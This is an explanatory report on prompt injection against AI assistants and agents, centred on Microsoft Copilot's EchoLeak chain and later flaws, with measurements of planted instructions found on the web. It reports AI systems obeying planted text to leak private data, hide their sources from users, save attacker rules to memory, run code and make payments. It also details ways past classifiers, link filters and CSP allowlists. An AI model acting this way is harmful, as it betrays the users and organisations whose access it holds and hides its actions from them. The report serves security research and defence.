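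An email agent can also fall for ordinary fraud. Varonis tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, with messages like those fraudsters send to employees. Bansal reports in *AI Email Agent Susceptible to Classic Phishing Tactics* that the agent sent cloud passwords, database secrets and customer records to outside addresses. Varonis ran the agent on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, each with an ordinary configuration and with one that warned about phishing. The warnings didn't prevent every leak. Both models now have stronger successors.

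Sometimes the victims send the data themselves. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes a set of attacks on office assistants that Zenity presented at the Black Hat USA security conference. In one, Salesforce's Einstein assistant changed customers' email addresses to point to an attacker's domain. No data left the company at that point, but any emails staff later sent to those customers would have gone to the attacker. Asking staff to confirm each outgoing email would do little good, because they would have no reason to doubt the addresses in their own records.

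An attack needs no channel back to the attacker if it steals no data, as when the supplier's email makes the kettle shop buy unwanted stock. *Invitation Is All You Need!* demonstrated 15 misuses of Google's Gemini assistants, in which planted text took over one assistant and used the permissions of others connected to it.

Tools usually leave evidence, such as a message in the sent folder or a log entry, but it is easy to misread because it names the user or the company as the one who acted. More people are also becoming exposed to this kind of attack. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a 2026 report by the security company Menlo, in which 36% of consumers had given AI agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts.

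### Records that the attacker can read

An attacker who can already read part of the victim's system can collect stolen data there, without an outgoing message. In the Supabase and ServiceNow demonstrations, the agent copied secrets into a support ticket that the attacker could open. In January 2026 Miggo Security showed that a calendar could serve the same purpose.

The attacker sent the victim an invitation with instructions in its description. The instructions had no effect until the victim asked Gemini about their schedule and it read the day's events, including the invitation. The Hacker News reports that Gemini then summarised the victim's private meetings, created a new event and put the summary in the event's description. The victim received a harmless reply, which according to Android Authority said that the time was free.

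Google already used a separate model to detect malicious instructions, but it missed the ones in Miggo Security's calendar invites because they looked innocent, according to Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (2026). Gemini summarises meetings and creates events for its users every day, so the wording contained little that a detector could flag.

The attack worked only if the attacker could see the new event. Miggo says many companies' calendar settings allowed this. A colleague or regular contractor would have had a better chance than a stranger, who would often have gained nothing. The victim could also have noticed the unfamiliar event, although people with busy calendars may not look closely. Google has fixed the flaw.

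A list of approved domains would not have prevented this leak, because the summary stayed inside Google Calendar. The Hacker News quotes a general warning from Praetorian, another security company, that any field, log, database entry or file a model can write to may become an exfiltration channel, however tightly the developer has restricted the chat window. In Praetorian's example, an assistant revealed its system prompt by encoding it and writing it into form fields.

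### Output that an application displays or runs

A model's output can also expose an application to older web attacks that developers already know how to prevent. OWASP calls this weakness improper output handling. It arises when an application trusts the model's text as it would its own code, even though an outsider may have influenced that text.

Suppose the kettle shop encodes its reviews correctly, so a script in a review never runs. A planted review can still get the chatbot to write a script into its reply. If the shop inserts that reply into the page without encoding it, the customer's browser runs the script with the same access as the shop's own code. This is cross-site scripting delivered through a language model.

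Assistants that write database queries are harder to protect. Some turn a question such as "Which kettles cost less than £40?" into an SQL command, which the application then runs. Parameterised queries don't solve the problem because the model writes the whole command, not only the value to look up. Instructions planted in a review could lead the model to query the customer table instead of the kettle table, and the database would accept the command if the shop's account has permission to read both.

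Assistants that work inside a browser can have a built-in ability to run scripts. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack on Anthropic's assistant for the Chrome browser, in which an email that the user had never opened caused the assistant to run a script. The script only displayed a message box, a common and harmless way to prove that code has run. The attack worked even in the mode that asks before acting, because the assistant's approval step for websites did not cover the function for running scripts. Ordinary cross-site scripting requires a flaw in the website, but Zenity calls its attack universal because the flaw is in the assistant, which leaves the website's owner with nothing to repair.

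Some agents run code on a server instead. In 2026 Salt Labs tested Manus, a general-purpose agent, by emailing hidden instructions to a Gmail account connected to it. Manus warned the user that the email was malicious, but the researchers concluded from its response that it had been trying to follow the instructions until a safety mechanism interrupted it. They then began looking for instructions that the mechanism would detect too late.

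After common encodings failed, the researchers used an obscure way of writing JavaScript with only a few different characters. TechRadar reports that Manus ran the program on its server while trying to decode the text. It warned the user about the email only afterwards. The program was a basic test statement, so the experiment shows that an email could run code, but not how much of the user's data an attacker could have reached. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and the attack no longer works.

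Rehberger had taken over Manus's server by another route in 2025. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* shows the agent using a tool that required no confirmation to open its programming environment to the internet, then giving the attacker the address and password.

Confirmation also fails if users can't tell what they are approving. The programming tool Cursor trusted certain built-in commands. Pillar Security found that an injected instruction could use them to change settings that other programs relied on, without the user noticing. The Hacker News reports that the changed settings could make a routine command run the attacker's code after the user approved it for good reasons.

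### Instructions that persist and spread

Most of these attacks end with the conversation. An attacker who gets an instruction into an assistant's memory can influence later conversations too.

OpenAI had anticipated this. Once ChatGPT had used a connected service such as Gmail, it could not use its memory in the same conversation, so an email could not write to the memory directly. ChatGPT also refused to open an attacker's web addresses if they came from memory. But Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use Gmail, and that a file the user shared could change the memory.

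In Radware's demonstration, the user shared such a file once, and it made ChatGPT save two rules to its memory. The first was to find an email with a particular subject line and follow its instructions whenever the user wrote a message. The second was to save anything sensitive the user mentioned. The memory contained no suspicious web address, because the addresses were in the email. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before it answered the user, even in new conversations. In another attack, which needed no exfiltration channel, Radware altered a medical history stored in the memory, leading ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

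Attackers can also steal an assistant's memories. Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes flaws in ChatGPT, some still present with GPT-5, that could leak stored memories and past conversations. In November 2026 The Hacker News reported a similar attack on Muse, Meta's personal agent. In a laboratory test by the security company NebuSec, one malicious web page extracted a user's private conversations and memories without triggering a request for approval. The researchers could extend the attack to the login details that Muse kept for other services. Meta has fixed every weakness NebuSec described.

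Radware's ZombieAgent attack could also spread from one user to another. In the technical demonstration, the attacker's email contained instructions for ChatGPT to collect addresses from the victim's inbox and leak them to the attacker's server, which then sent the same email to each address. Radware's advisory for companies, *ZombieAgent* (2026), instead describes agents forwarding such emails themselves. Sending from the server gives defenders an opportunity, because the emails come from an outsider instead of a trusted colleague and stop if someone shuts the server down.

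Such an attack spreads if each victim leads to more than one new victim on average. If ChatGPT leaks k addresses per victim, a share f of their owners have connected ChatGPT to their mailbox, and the attack works on a share p of those users, each victim leads to k × f × p new ones. With 30 addresses, 10% of owners connected and a 50% success rate, that is 1.5, so the attack spreads. With only 5% connected, it is 0.75, and the attack dies out. These numbers are invented, and real growth would slow as the attack kept reaching the same people, because colleagues' address books overlap. The share of people who connect an assistant to their mailbox matters as much as the model's resistance to the attack, and that share is rising.

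## EchoLeak: how one email could expose a company's data

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group at Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal a company's confidential data by sending one email to an employee. The employee didn't have to open it. When the employee later asked Microsoft 365 Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the email's instructions, and send private data to the attacker's server while it answered. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak and called the attack zero-click, meaning the victim only has to use the product normally.

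Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft the same month, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). *EchoLeak*, a September 2025 academic analysis by Pavan Reddy and Aditya Sanjay Gujral, dates the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. Aim Labs released the details the same day.

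Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real company. Ravia, writing for Aim Labs, reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. The US government's cybersecurity agency also recorded no exploitation, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Outsiders can't easily check this, because the leaked data would have passed through Microsoft's servers.

Reddy and Gujral credit Aim Labs with the discovery in their paper, though some web pages credit the two of them. They state that they worked only from public information and ran no experiments, so Ravia's account is the main evidence for how the attack worked.

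### How the email reached the model

Microsoft's first safeguard was an injection classifier. Aim Labs got the email past it by wording the instructions as if they were for the employee and never mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot. Ravia partly blames a shortage of training data, since few good collections of real injections exist and an attacker can write about any topic in any tone or language.

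If the classifier had caught this email, the attack would have failed, because every later step depended on the model reading it. But the attacker could have reworded the email and tried again. The same researchers got past Microsoft's classifier once more in 2026.

After the email got past the classifier, Copilot's search still had to select it from thousands of others in the mailbox when the employee asked a question. Microsoft doesn't publish how this search works, so Ravia explains the problem using a common design. A model called an encoder represents each fragment of text as numbers, which define a point in a space with many dimensions. Fragments with similar meanings get nearby points. The employee's question also becomes a point, and the search returns the fragments closest to it. An email about one subject occupies one point, so the search will return it only for questions about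 that subject.

Aim Labs solved this with what it called RAG spraying, which spreads the attacker's text over as many points as possible. An attacker can do this with many short emails, or with one long email that the search splits into fragments. Aim Labs used a long email presented as complete guides to subjects employees often ask about, such as starting a new job, human resources and leave of absence, and repeated the attack instructions under every heading. Questions about leave and about new employees could retrieve different fragments, but each fragment contained everything the attack needed.

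The researchers had also considered altering the characters in a text. Swapping some letters for similar symbols, or adding random characters, leaves the text readable to a language model but can move it far in the encoder's space. They measured the change with cosine similarity, which for two points a and b is a·b / (|a||b|). It equals 1 when the points lie in the same direction and falls as they diverge. With one of OpenAI's encoders, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, lower than the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". An attacker who knew the encoder could therefore choose altered copies that covered the space evenly. Aim Labs didn't know which encoder Copilot used, so it relied on the headings.

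Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the long email for questions on various topics, which shows that spraying worked. But Ravia gives no success rate, so it is unclear how often a typical employee would have triggered the leak. Employees were safe if they never used Copilot or if their questions didn't match any of the headings.

Limiting how many fragments the search takes from one email would have reduced the attacker's chances but not eliminated them. A stricter rule would keep email from unknown outside senders out of answers about internal matters. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" under such a rule. The rule would have covered most of the questions that Aim Labs' headings targeted, whether or not the attack needed a click. It would not have protected an employee who asked Copilot to summarise the day's mail, because that request requires reading outside email.

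### What the model could leak

Once Copilot retrieved the email, its text was in the same context as the employee's question and the internal documents found to answer it. The email instructed the model to pick the most sensitive information in that context and attach it to a web address. Aim Labs calls this step an LLM scope violation.

According to Ravia, the attack could expose the whole chat history, anything Copilot had retrieved, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. The attacker could not simply download the mailbox, and had to let the model decide what was most sensitive. An employee who opened a new chat to ask about annual leave might have exposed very little, but asking the same question after an hour discussing a planned acquisition could have exposed much more.

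Microsoft had no separate safeguard at this step. A model that always ignored instructions in outside email would have stopped every version of the attack, but no available model could guarantee that. Reddy and Gujral recommend marking outside text so that the model treats it as data, which makes the model less likely to follow instructions in it. Once the model had followed the email's instructions, the remaining safeguards could act only on its answer.

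### How the data got out

Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but Microsoft's filter recognised only the usual Markdown form, which gives the address right after the link's text. Markdown also allows footnote-style links, which put a label after the text and give the address elsewhere. A link written this way stayed in the answer. If the employee clicked it, the browser sent the private data to the attacker's website as part of the address.

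This was the one-click version of EchoLeak. A filter that recognised both forms would have stopped both this version and the zero-click one, which used the same gap. But another unusual notation might have reopened the gap, and Ravia lists several variations that worked. Checking the links after the software had converted the answer into a web page would have been more robust, because the original notation would no longer have mattered.

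Aim Labs removed the need for a click by replacing the link with an image. Markdown's syntax for images is almost the same as for links, and the footnote-style form also got past the filter. If Copilot had not displayed images, the zero-click version would have failed, but the one-click version would still have worked.

Copilot's CSP blocked images from the attacker's server but allowed them from about 30 domains and groups of domains, most of them Microsoft's. Aim Labs searched these for a service that would fetch an outside address on request.

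The first such service was in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing files and internal web pages. It worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site, which was unlikely if they had never heard of it. The researchers then found a service in Microsoft Teams that required no invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the CSP allowed. The Teams service, running on Microsoft's servers, then requested the attacker's address, which contained the private data.

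Willison describes the Teams address as an open redirect, which sends the browser from an allowed site to another one. Ravia instead says that the browser would not follow a redirect when it expected an image, so Aim Labs needed a server that would make the second request itself. Restricting redirects in the browser would therefore not have stopped the leak.

If Microsoft had fixed only the Teams service, it would have blocked only this variant. The SharePoint route would still have worked on employees who accepted the invitation, and the one-click link, which the CSP did not cover, would have worked on everyone else. The list of allowed domains that Ravia published in 2025 also included Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which two later attacks used to get data out.

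The attack also kept the email out of Copilot's list of sources. Copilot normally shows which documents it used, but the email included an instruction to its "recipient" never to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot followed that instruction. Reddy and Gujral suggest that the employee would have seen at most a broken link or image. Listing the email would not have stopped the leak, but an unfamiliar source might have made someone suspicious. If the search software compiled the list instead of the model, the list would not depend on whether the model followed the attacker's instructions.

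### What is known about the repair

Reddy and Gujral rate eight defences against each part of the attack. They expect a strict CSP, other controls on outgoing requests, and human approval of outside content to stop the zero-click leak. They expect marking text, or using only internal sources by default, to fail against the leak when used alone.

These ratings are predictions. The authors state that they ran no tests, and the table's caption calls it theoretical, although one sentence in the paper refers to "our tests". The rating for internal sources conflicts with their argument that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot excludes email from unknown outsiders. The difference may depend on how strictly Copilot applies that rule, which the paper does not explain.

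Microsoft's public record of EchoLeak doesn't describe the technical changes. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now removes footnote-style links and embedded images from outside text, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications. Removing links from the email makes it harder for an attacker to give the model an address. The attacker may still describe the address in pieces and have the model assemble it, as researchers did in a later attack on Microsoft's consumer assistant.

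### Whether EchoLeak was the first of its kind

In June 2025, Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* called EchoLeak "a world first". Ravia made several versions of this claim. The most careful is that EchoLeak was the first zero-click attack on a widely used generative AI product that relied mainly on an AI weakness, needed no specific behaviour from the user, and was not limited in which data it could take. Ravia acknowledged that earlier attacks had stolen data, but only when users directed a chatbot to a malicious source, or with tight limits on what the attacker could get.

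On the day of publication, Willison responded that he had seen the same basic attack in "a dozen different products". In each, planted instructions made a model read private data and put it in a web address. He considered EchoLeak an extended variant and saw no need for the new term "LLM scope violation".

In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Johann Rehberger dates data theft through images in chatbot answers to 2023 and traces it to his own work on Bing Chat and a post by Roman Samoilenko. Microsoft was the first company to acknowledge and fix the problem, followed by the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Microsoft therefore knew about this kind of leak two years before EchoLeak, and Copilot's link filter and CSP show that it had prepared for the obvious versions.

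Rehberger had already extracted an email through ChatGPT's plugins in 2023, so the broadest claims about EchoLeak are wrong. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to cause concrete data theft from an AI system in production, and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. If "weaponized" means that criminals used the attack, the word doesn't apply to EchoLeak.

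Ravia's careful version of the claim is more plausible. In Rehberger's ChatGPT demonstration, the user asked the assistant to open the attacker's page, whereas an EchoLeak attacker needed only an employee's email address. Neither Willison nor Rehberger names an earlier attack that meets all of Ravia's conditions, but they are right that the pattern was not new. Aim Labs added a way to deliver the instructions without the user's involvement, and showed that one attack chain could defeat several safeguards built to stop such attacks.

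### Later attacks that began with a link

Varonis found three more flaws in Microsoft's assistants, starting with Reprompt. Each attack began when a user clicked a genuine Microsoft link that contained the attacker's question, so no email had to pass an injection classifier or turn up in a search.

BeyondMachines reports that Varonis disclosed Reprompt, which affected the consumer Copilot assistant, to Microsoft on 31 August 2025 and that Microsoft fixed it on 13 January 2026. Copilot could open web addresses, but it usually required a reason and could remove sensitive data from an address first. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes how the researchers disguised the request as a puzzle in which Copilot had to assemble the address. They then found that the safeguard against leaks covered only the first web request. When they told Copilot to do everything twice, it removed a secret phrase from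 the first address but included it in the second.

The attacker's server could then reply with new instructions. In the demonstration, successive replies contained requests for the time, the user's location, everything Copilot knew about the user, and a summary of their last conversation. The exchange continued even if the user closed the tab. Anyone who inspected the original link would have seen only the first request.

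CoSnitch affected the same assistant. In Reprompt, the question in the link ran immediately, but by the time of CoSnitch, the link only filled in the text box and the user had to press Enter. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes how the researchers asked Copilot why a question could not run automatically. Copilot mentioned an undocumented setting and said that Microsoft had disabled it. The researchers added the setting to a link, and the question ran without a further click.

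Copilot could then search the victim's connected accounts, including Gmail and Google Drive, and send what it found to the attacker by opening a web address. In one test it retrieved an email containing a password. The researchers also found a weakness that didn't require such a link. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a malicious page, hidden text on the page could add instructions to Copilot's memory, where they stayed until the user deleted them.

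Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, before Microsoft had released the Reprompt fix, and Microsoft fixed CoSnitch on 18 August 2026. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), the flaw also affected the business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Microsoft's advisory lists only "Copilot Web".

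SearchLeak did affect the business version. Microsoft 365 Copilot's search page also accepted a question in a link, and it could search everything the user was allowed to open, including email, calendar entries and company files. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) shows that Microsoft's safeguard converted dangerous HTML in the answer into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then.

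The image address pointed to Bing, which the CSP allowed. Bing's image search then fetched an address on the attacker's server to analyse the supposed picture. In the demonstration, that address contained an email's subject line, so an attacker could steal a login code that appeared there.

Varonis argues that the SearchLeak attack needed every part of its chain, so fixing any one part would have stopped it. EchoLeak was harder to stop because its link could still leak data after the image or the CSP was fixed. Checking the finished answer would have caught EchoLeak's footnote-style links, but such a check can come too late if the browser displays the text before the answer is complete.

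### Later attacks that began with a document or email

Unlike the link attacks, EchoLeak had to get an outsider's text into an employee's conversation. The attacks described in two later sets of findings on Microsoft 365 Copilot also did this.

In autumn 2025 Rehberger noticed that Copilot could display small web pages inside a chat. Copilot removed ordinary images from these pages, but the content security policy (CSP) was more permissive about fonts, so a page's stylesheet could load one from Rehberger's own server. Embrace The Red describes a demonstration in which a user opened a shared Word document containing planted instructions and typed a greeting to Copilot. Copilot then found a particular email and put its contents into the font's address. The preview that loaded the font was hidden by default, so the instructions also told Copilot to show it.

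Rehberger named these findings Copirate 365. He reported the font leak on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 5 March 2026. He also found that the CSP differed between the websites that hosted Copilot. Some lists of allowed domains included test systems, and a few entries seemed to contain employees' usernames. He concluded that the CSP was not a reliable security boundary for Copilot.

In a related attack, a planted document made Copilot save an instruction to its memory, and Copilot then leaked passwords that the user pasted into later chats. Microsoft fixed this in December 2025. In April 2026, its documentation still stated that changes to Copilot's memory left no entries in the audit log, so a company might have struggled to tell whether anyone had been affected.

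The closest repeat of EchoLeak came from the same research team, which became Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought Aim Security. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three new zero-click chains in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The researchers used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. All three chains started with an email that the employee did not have to open.

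Microsoft's injection defences failed for much the same reason as before. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* quotes the researchers as saying that Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one that looked like a routine business requirement. Copilot then found confidential data and could send it out in three ways:

- It put the data in an image address, which Bing fetched. TechRadar names Teams instead, but Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* both name Bing.
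- It created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing an address with the data in it. Microsoft's background software later opened the address, even if the chat had ended.
- It ran a program that sent the data directly to the attacker's server, although Microsoft's documentation stated that the environment for such programs blocked outgoing traffic.

Cato knew of no affected customers. According to Punto Informatico, Microsoft received the reports between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and the repairs followed between 17 September and 15 November.

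| Flaw and date fixed | How the text got in | What the model could reach | How the data got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, May 2025 | Email | Chat history and retrieved company data | Image fetched through Teams, or a clicked link |
| Reprompt, January 2026 | Clicked link | Personal details and past chats | Copilot opened a web address |
| Copirate 365, March 2026 | Shared document | Email and other data the user could open | Font loaded by the browser |
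| SearchLeak, by June 2026 | Clicked link | Email, calendar and company files | Image fetched through Bing |
| CoSnitch, August 2026 | Clicked link | Connected accounts, past chats and memory | Copilot opened a web address |
| ReLeak, September to November 2026 | Email | Email, files and other data the user could open | Image fetched through Bing, generated file, or program |

In every case the attacker borrowed the user's own access. Reprompt and CoSnitch affected the consumer assistant, and the others affected the business version.

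### Why the severity scores disagree

Published scores for these flaws are a poor guide to which was worst. They come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that turns a few judgements into a number from 0 to 10, including how difficult the attack is, whether the victim has to do anything, and whether the attacker can read or alter data. The company that publishes a flaw and the US National Vulnerability Database can each score it.

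| Flaw | CVE number | Microsoft's score | US database's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | CVE-2025-32711 | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| Copirate 365 | CVE-2026-24299 | 5.3 | None listed |
| SearchLeak | CVE-2026-42824 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| CoSnitch | CVE-2026-24301 | 8.8 | Not yet scored in September 2026 |
| ReLeak, program route | CVE-2026-78501 | 8.6 | Not reported |

Microsoft judged that EchoLeak crossed from one system into another and could alter some data. The US database's score reflects neither judgment, which explains the whole difference between the two scores.

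Microsoft and the US database disagreed about SearchLeak only on whether the victim had to do anything. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, states that user interaction is required. The US database added its analysis four days later, reproduced in CVEFeed's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), which assumes that no interaction is needed. Varonis' attack needed a click, so Microsoft's score of 6.5 fits the published evidence better.

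Microsoft also labelled SearchLeak "Critical" on its own separate scale, and Varonis described this as the maximum severity rating. That may be why TechRadar reported a rating of 10 out of 10, which neither score supports. SearchLeak is easy to confuse with EchoLeak because Microsoft gave both records the same title and the US database scored both flaws 7.5.

CoSnitch scored higher than SearchLeak even though it affected only the consumer assistant. Microsoft judged that CoSnitch could alter data and disrupt the service, while SearchLeak could only expose data. According to the record in GCVE (2026), Microsoft considered the Copirate 365 attack difficult and dependent on the victim's actions. The scoring formula doesn't account for the value of the data, so a family calendar counts the same as a company's acquisition plans.

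### Whether the fix closed the class

Microsoft's 2025 fix stopped the EchoLeak chain that Aim Labs had reported, but emails could still make Copilot leak company data. ReLeak is the clearest evidence, because it attacked the same product through the same entry point with the same kind of disguise. Its image route also repeated EchoLeak's last step, with a different Microsoft service making the outside request.

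Bing was on the allowlist that Ravia published in June 2025, and Varonis used it to get data out in SearchLeak. Microsoft published its record of that flaw on 4 June 2026. Less than three months later, Cato had reported another leak through Bing. It's unclear from the public descriptions whether both attacks used the same Bing function, so Microsoft may have fixed one and missed another. Either way, an allowed domain was still dangerous after two published warnings about services that fetch outside addresses.

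The link attacks are weaker evidence against the 2025 fix because they entered through a feature that EchoLeak never used, and two of the three affected a different product. But they show that protecting incoming email would not have been enough to protect Copilot's users.

Some evidence suggests progress. Copilot refused direct instructions in the ReLeak tests, and the consumer assistant consistently blocked the malicious file when Rehberger repeated one of his attacks in 2026. Microsoft fixed all three ReLeak flaws within four months of the first report, whereas CoSnitch had taken about eight. But according to Infosecurity Magazine, the Cato researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made".

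Rehberger argues that Microsoft can realistically control only how data leaves in such an attack, since Copilot has to read private data and outside text to do its job. New features keep adding ways for data to leave, and he reported the font leak within weeks of first noticing the preview feature that made it possible. Two of the three ReLeak routes used Copilot's ability to create files and run programs, and a browser's CSP has no effect on either.

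## What is known about attacks outside research

Researchers built EchoLeak and its successors, and no one has reported a real company losing data to them. Reports about what other people have done with prompt injection often merge five kinds of evidence, which would look like this in the kettle shop:

| Evidence | In the kettle shop |
|---|---|
| A demonstrated flaw | A researcher's test shows that a planted review can make the chatbot email order details |
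| Planted text | Someone finds a review containing instructions for AI systems |
| An attempt against a live system | Records show that the chatbot read such a review |
| A successful attack | The chatbot sent the email |
| Measured damage | The shop knows whose details leaked or how much money it lost |

News reports tend to place a finding further down this table than its evidence supports. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw AI Agent Flaws Could Enable Prompt Injection and Data Exfiltration* (March 2026) called the risks in OpenClaw "not hypothetical", but the evidence was a test by PromptArmor. AI News wrote that web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' agents and attributed the warning to Google, but Google's researchers had found planted instructions and no hijacked agent.

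### Instructions on public web pages

Most measurements are of planted text, because anyone can search public pages for it. Khodayari and Acharya searched 1.2 billion Common Crawl pages for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The pages made up about half of the October 2025 copy and came from 24.8 million hosts (server names such as shop.example.com).

The search produced 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches into groups and checked the unclear ones individually. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, about 8 of every million pages searched. The pages belonged to 285 hosts, about 1 in 87,000.

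The researchers found another 3,312 instructions through Censys and Shodan, search engines for computers connected to the internet. They searched these for known phrases, so only the Common Crawl figures show how widespread such instructions are. The table covers the whole collection and counts some instructions under more than one aim.

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
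| Protect content or personal information | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

About 95% of the disruptive instructions asked for useless output, such as a list of random numbers. Of the 13 that tried to steal data, nine asked for the system prompt and four for other secrets. The wording was repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of all the instructions.

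Khodayari and Acharya describe their count as a lower bound. It misses disguised wording, most languages other than English, instructions in images, and pages that require a login. They may also have counted some harmless text, because they accepted every match in a response header without checking it, reasoning that such phrases have no normal place there. Finding such a phrase in a header is good evidence that someone wrote it for an AI system, but not that they meant any harm.

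A later scan by Signals Corps, a company that sells protection for AI agents, looked only at HTTP headers. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) examined 217,097,223 responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 copy of the web, and found 7,959 sites that sent a header addressed to AI systems. Most of these sites (7,271) only directed AI systems to another resource, usually an llms.txt file, which describes the site for them. Thirty sites, or 0.4% of those with AI headers, sent injection attempts, and Andrews classed 22 of the 30 as pranks. A detector that relied on header names alone would have wrongly flagged another 910 sites. In a separate scan of llms.txt files from 113,457 sites, Signals Corps found two injection attempts.

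Khodayari and Acharya found 5,408 instructions in headers in their Common Crawl data, counting an instruction again on every page where it appeared. A single server setting can add the same header to every page of a site, so the total may include many copies of the same instruction.

In April 2026 Google, which sells AI assistants and security services, published its own search of Common Crawl. Its researchers looked for known phrases, had Gemini judge the purpose of each passage, and checked the results by hand. They found jokes, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion, attempts to keep AI systems away, and a few attempts at theft or destruction.

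The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so this could be a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Google saw few advanced attacks, such as the data theft methods that security researchers published in 2025, and concluded that attackers were not yet using this research on a large scale.

In 2024 the security company Kaspersky reported on its research site, Securelist, that it had searched the open web and its own collections of email and scam pages. It selected just under 1,000 pages containing phrases typical of prompt injection. The injections among them came from job applicants, advertisers, people protesting against AI, and social media users mocking bots. Kaspersky found no malicious use in spam emails or scam pages. By 2026, other security companies had found some, but the searches differ too much to measure the growth.

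### Criminal use

The clearest early case was a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The scammer used prompt injection to try to get the page past an AI system that reviews advertisements. Unit 42, the research group of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes the case in *Fooling AI Agents* (2026). It found 24 injection attempts, hidden by different methods that the scammer had labelled in the code. The injected text included a claim that a compliance team had already approved the advertisement.

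The purpose was criminal, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this kind of text had fooled a working ad checker. Its description of prompt injection on the web as "actively weaponized" is fair in the sense that criminals have planted instructions, but it could mislead readers into thinking that the instructions worked.

The most common aims among the injections Unit 42 detected were irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). These are shares of its own detections, not of all web pages or attacks. Because defenders rarely see which injections succeed, Unit 42 rated each injection's severity by its intended effect. A hidden instruction for an AI system to delete its database was rated "critical", whether or not any model would obey it.

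Forcepoint, another security vendor, published ten prompt injection payloads found in the wild in April 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one with instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. Forcepoint took the exact amount and detailed steps as evidence that the author meant it for immediate use, though a prankster could have included the same details. Unit 42 had also reported a hidden instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal in March, so the two companies may have found the same text, and adding up vendors' lists could count it twice.

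Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) compares the Google and Forcepoint findings. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint thought similar wording on several sites pointed to shared tools.

Zscaler, which also sells protection, found two campaigns whose way of making money was more obvious. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the attackers first raised their sites' search rankings. One site imitated the documentation for a programming library. Its hidden text told coding agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error and how to pay the attacker in cryptocurrency. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the real DeBank site.

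Zscaler ran its own agent against the sites with 26 models, and with four of them the agent made the payment. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but only when they had no trusted reference to the real one. Both now have stronger successors. The sites are evidence of text planted for a criminal purpose, but Zscaler's own agent made the payments in a test environment, so they are evidence only of a flaw.

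Attackers also plant instructions in software that people install for their agents. Ox Security, another vendor, analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Ox found prompt injection or tool poisoning (hiding instructions in a tool's description) in 22% of the MCP servers it had already flagged as suspicious.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection. This is evidence that they intend to use the technique, and such tools could make attacks take less effort.

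### Attempts against live systems

Cloudflare runs customers' programs on its servers and uses AI to look for malicious ones. Its *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 it found programs containing text meant to mislead that AI. This is better evidence of an attempted attack than a planted web page, because the customers submitted the text to the company whose system they wanted to deceive. Cloudflare, which also sells protection, then ran its own tests of how such text affects various models.

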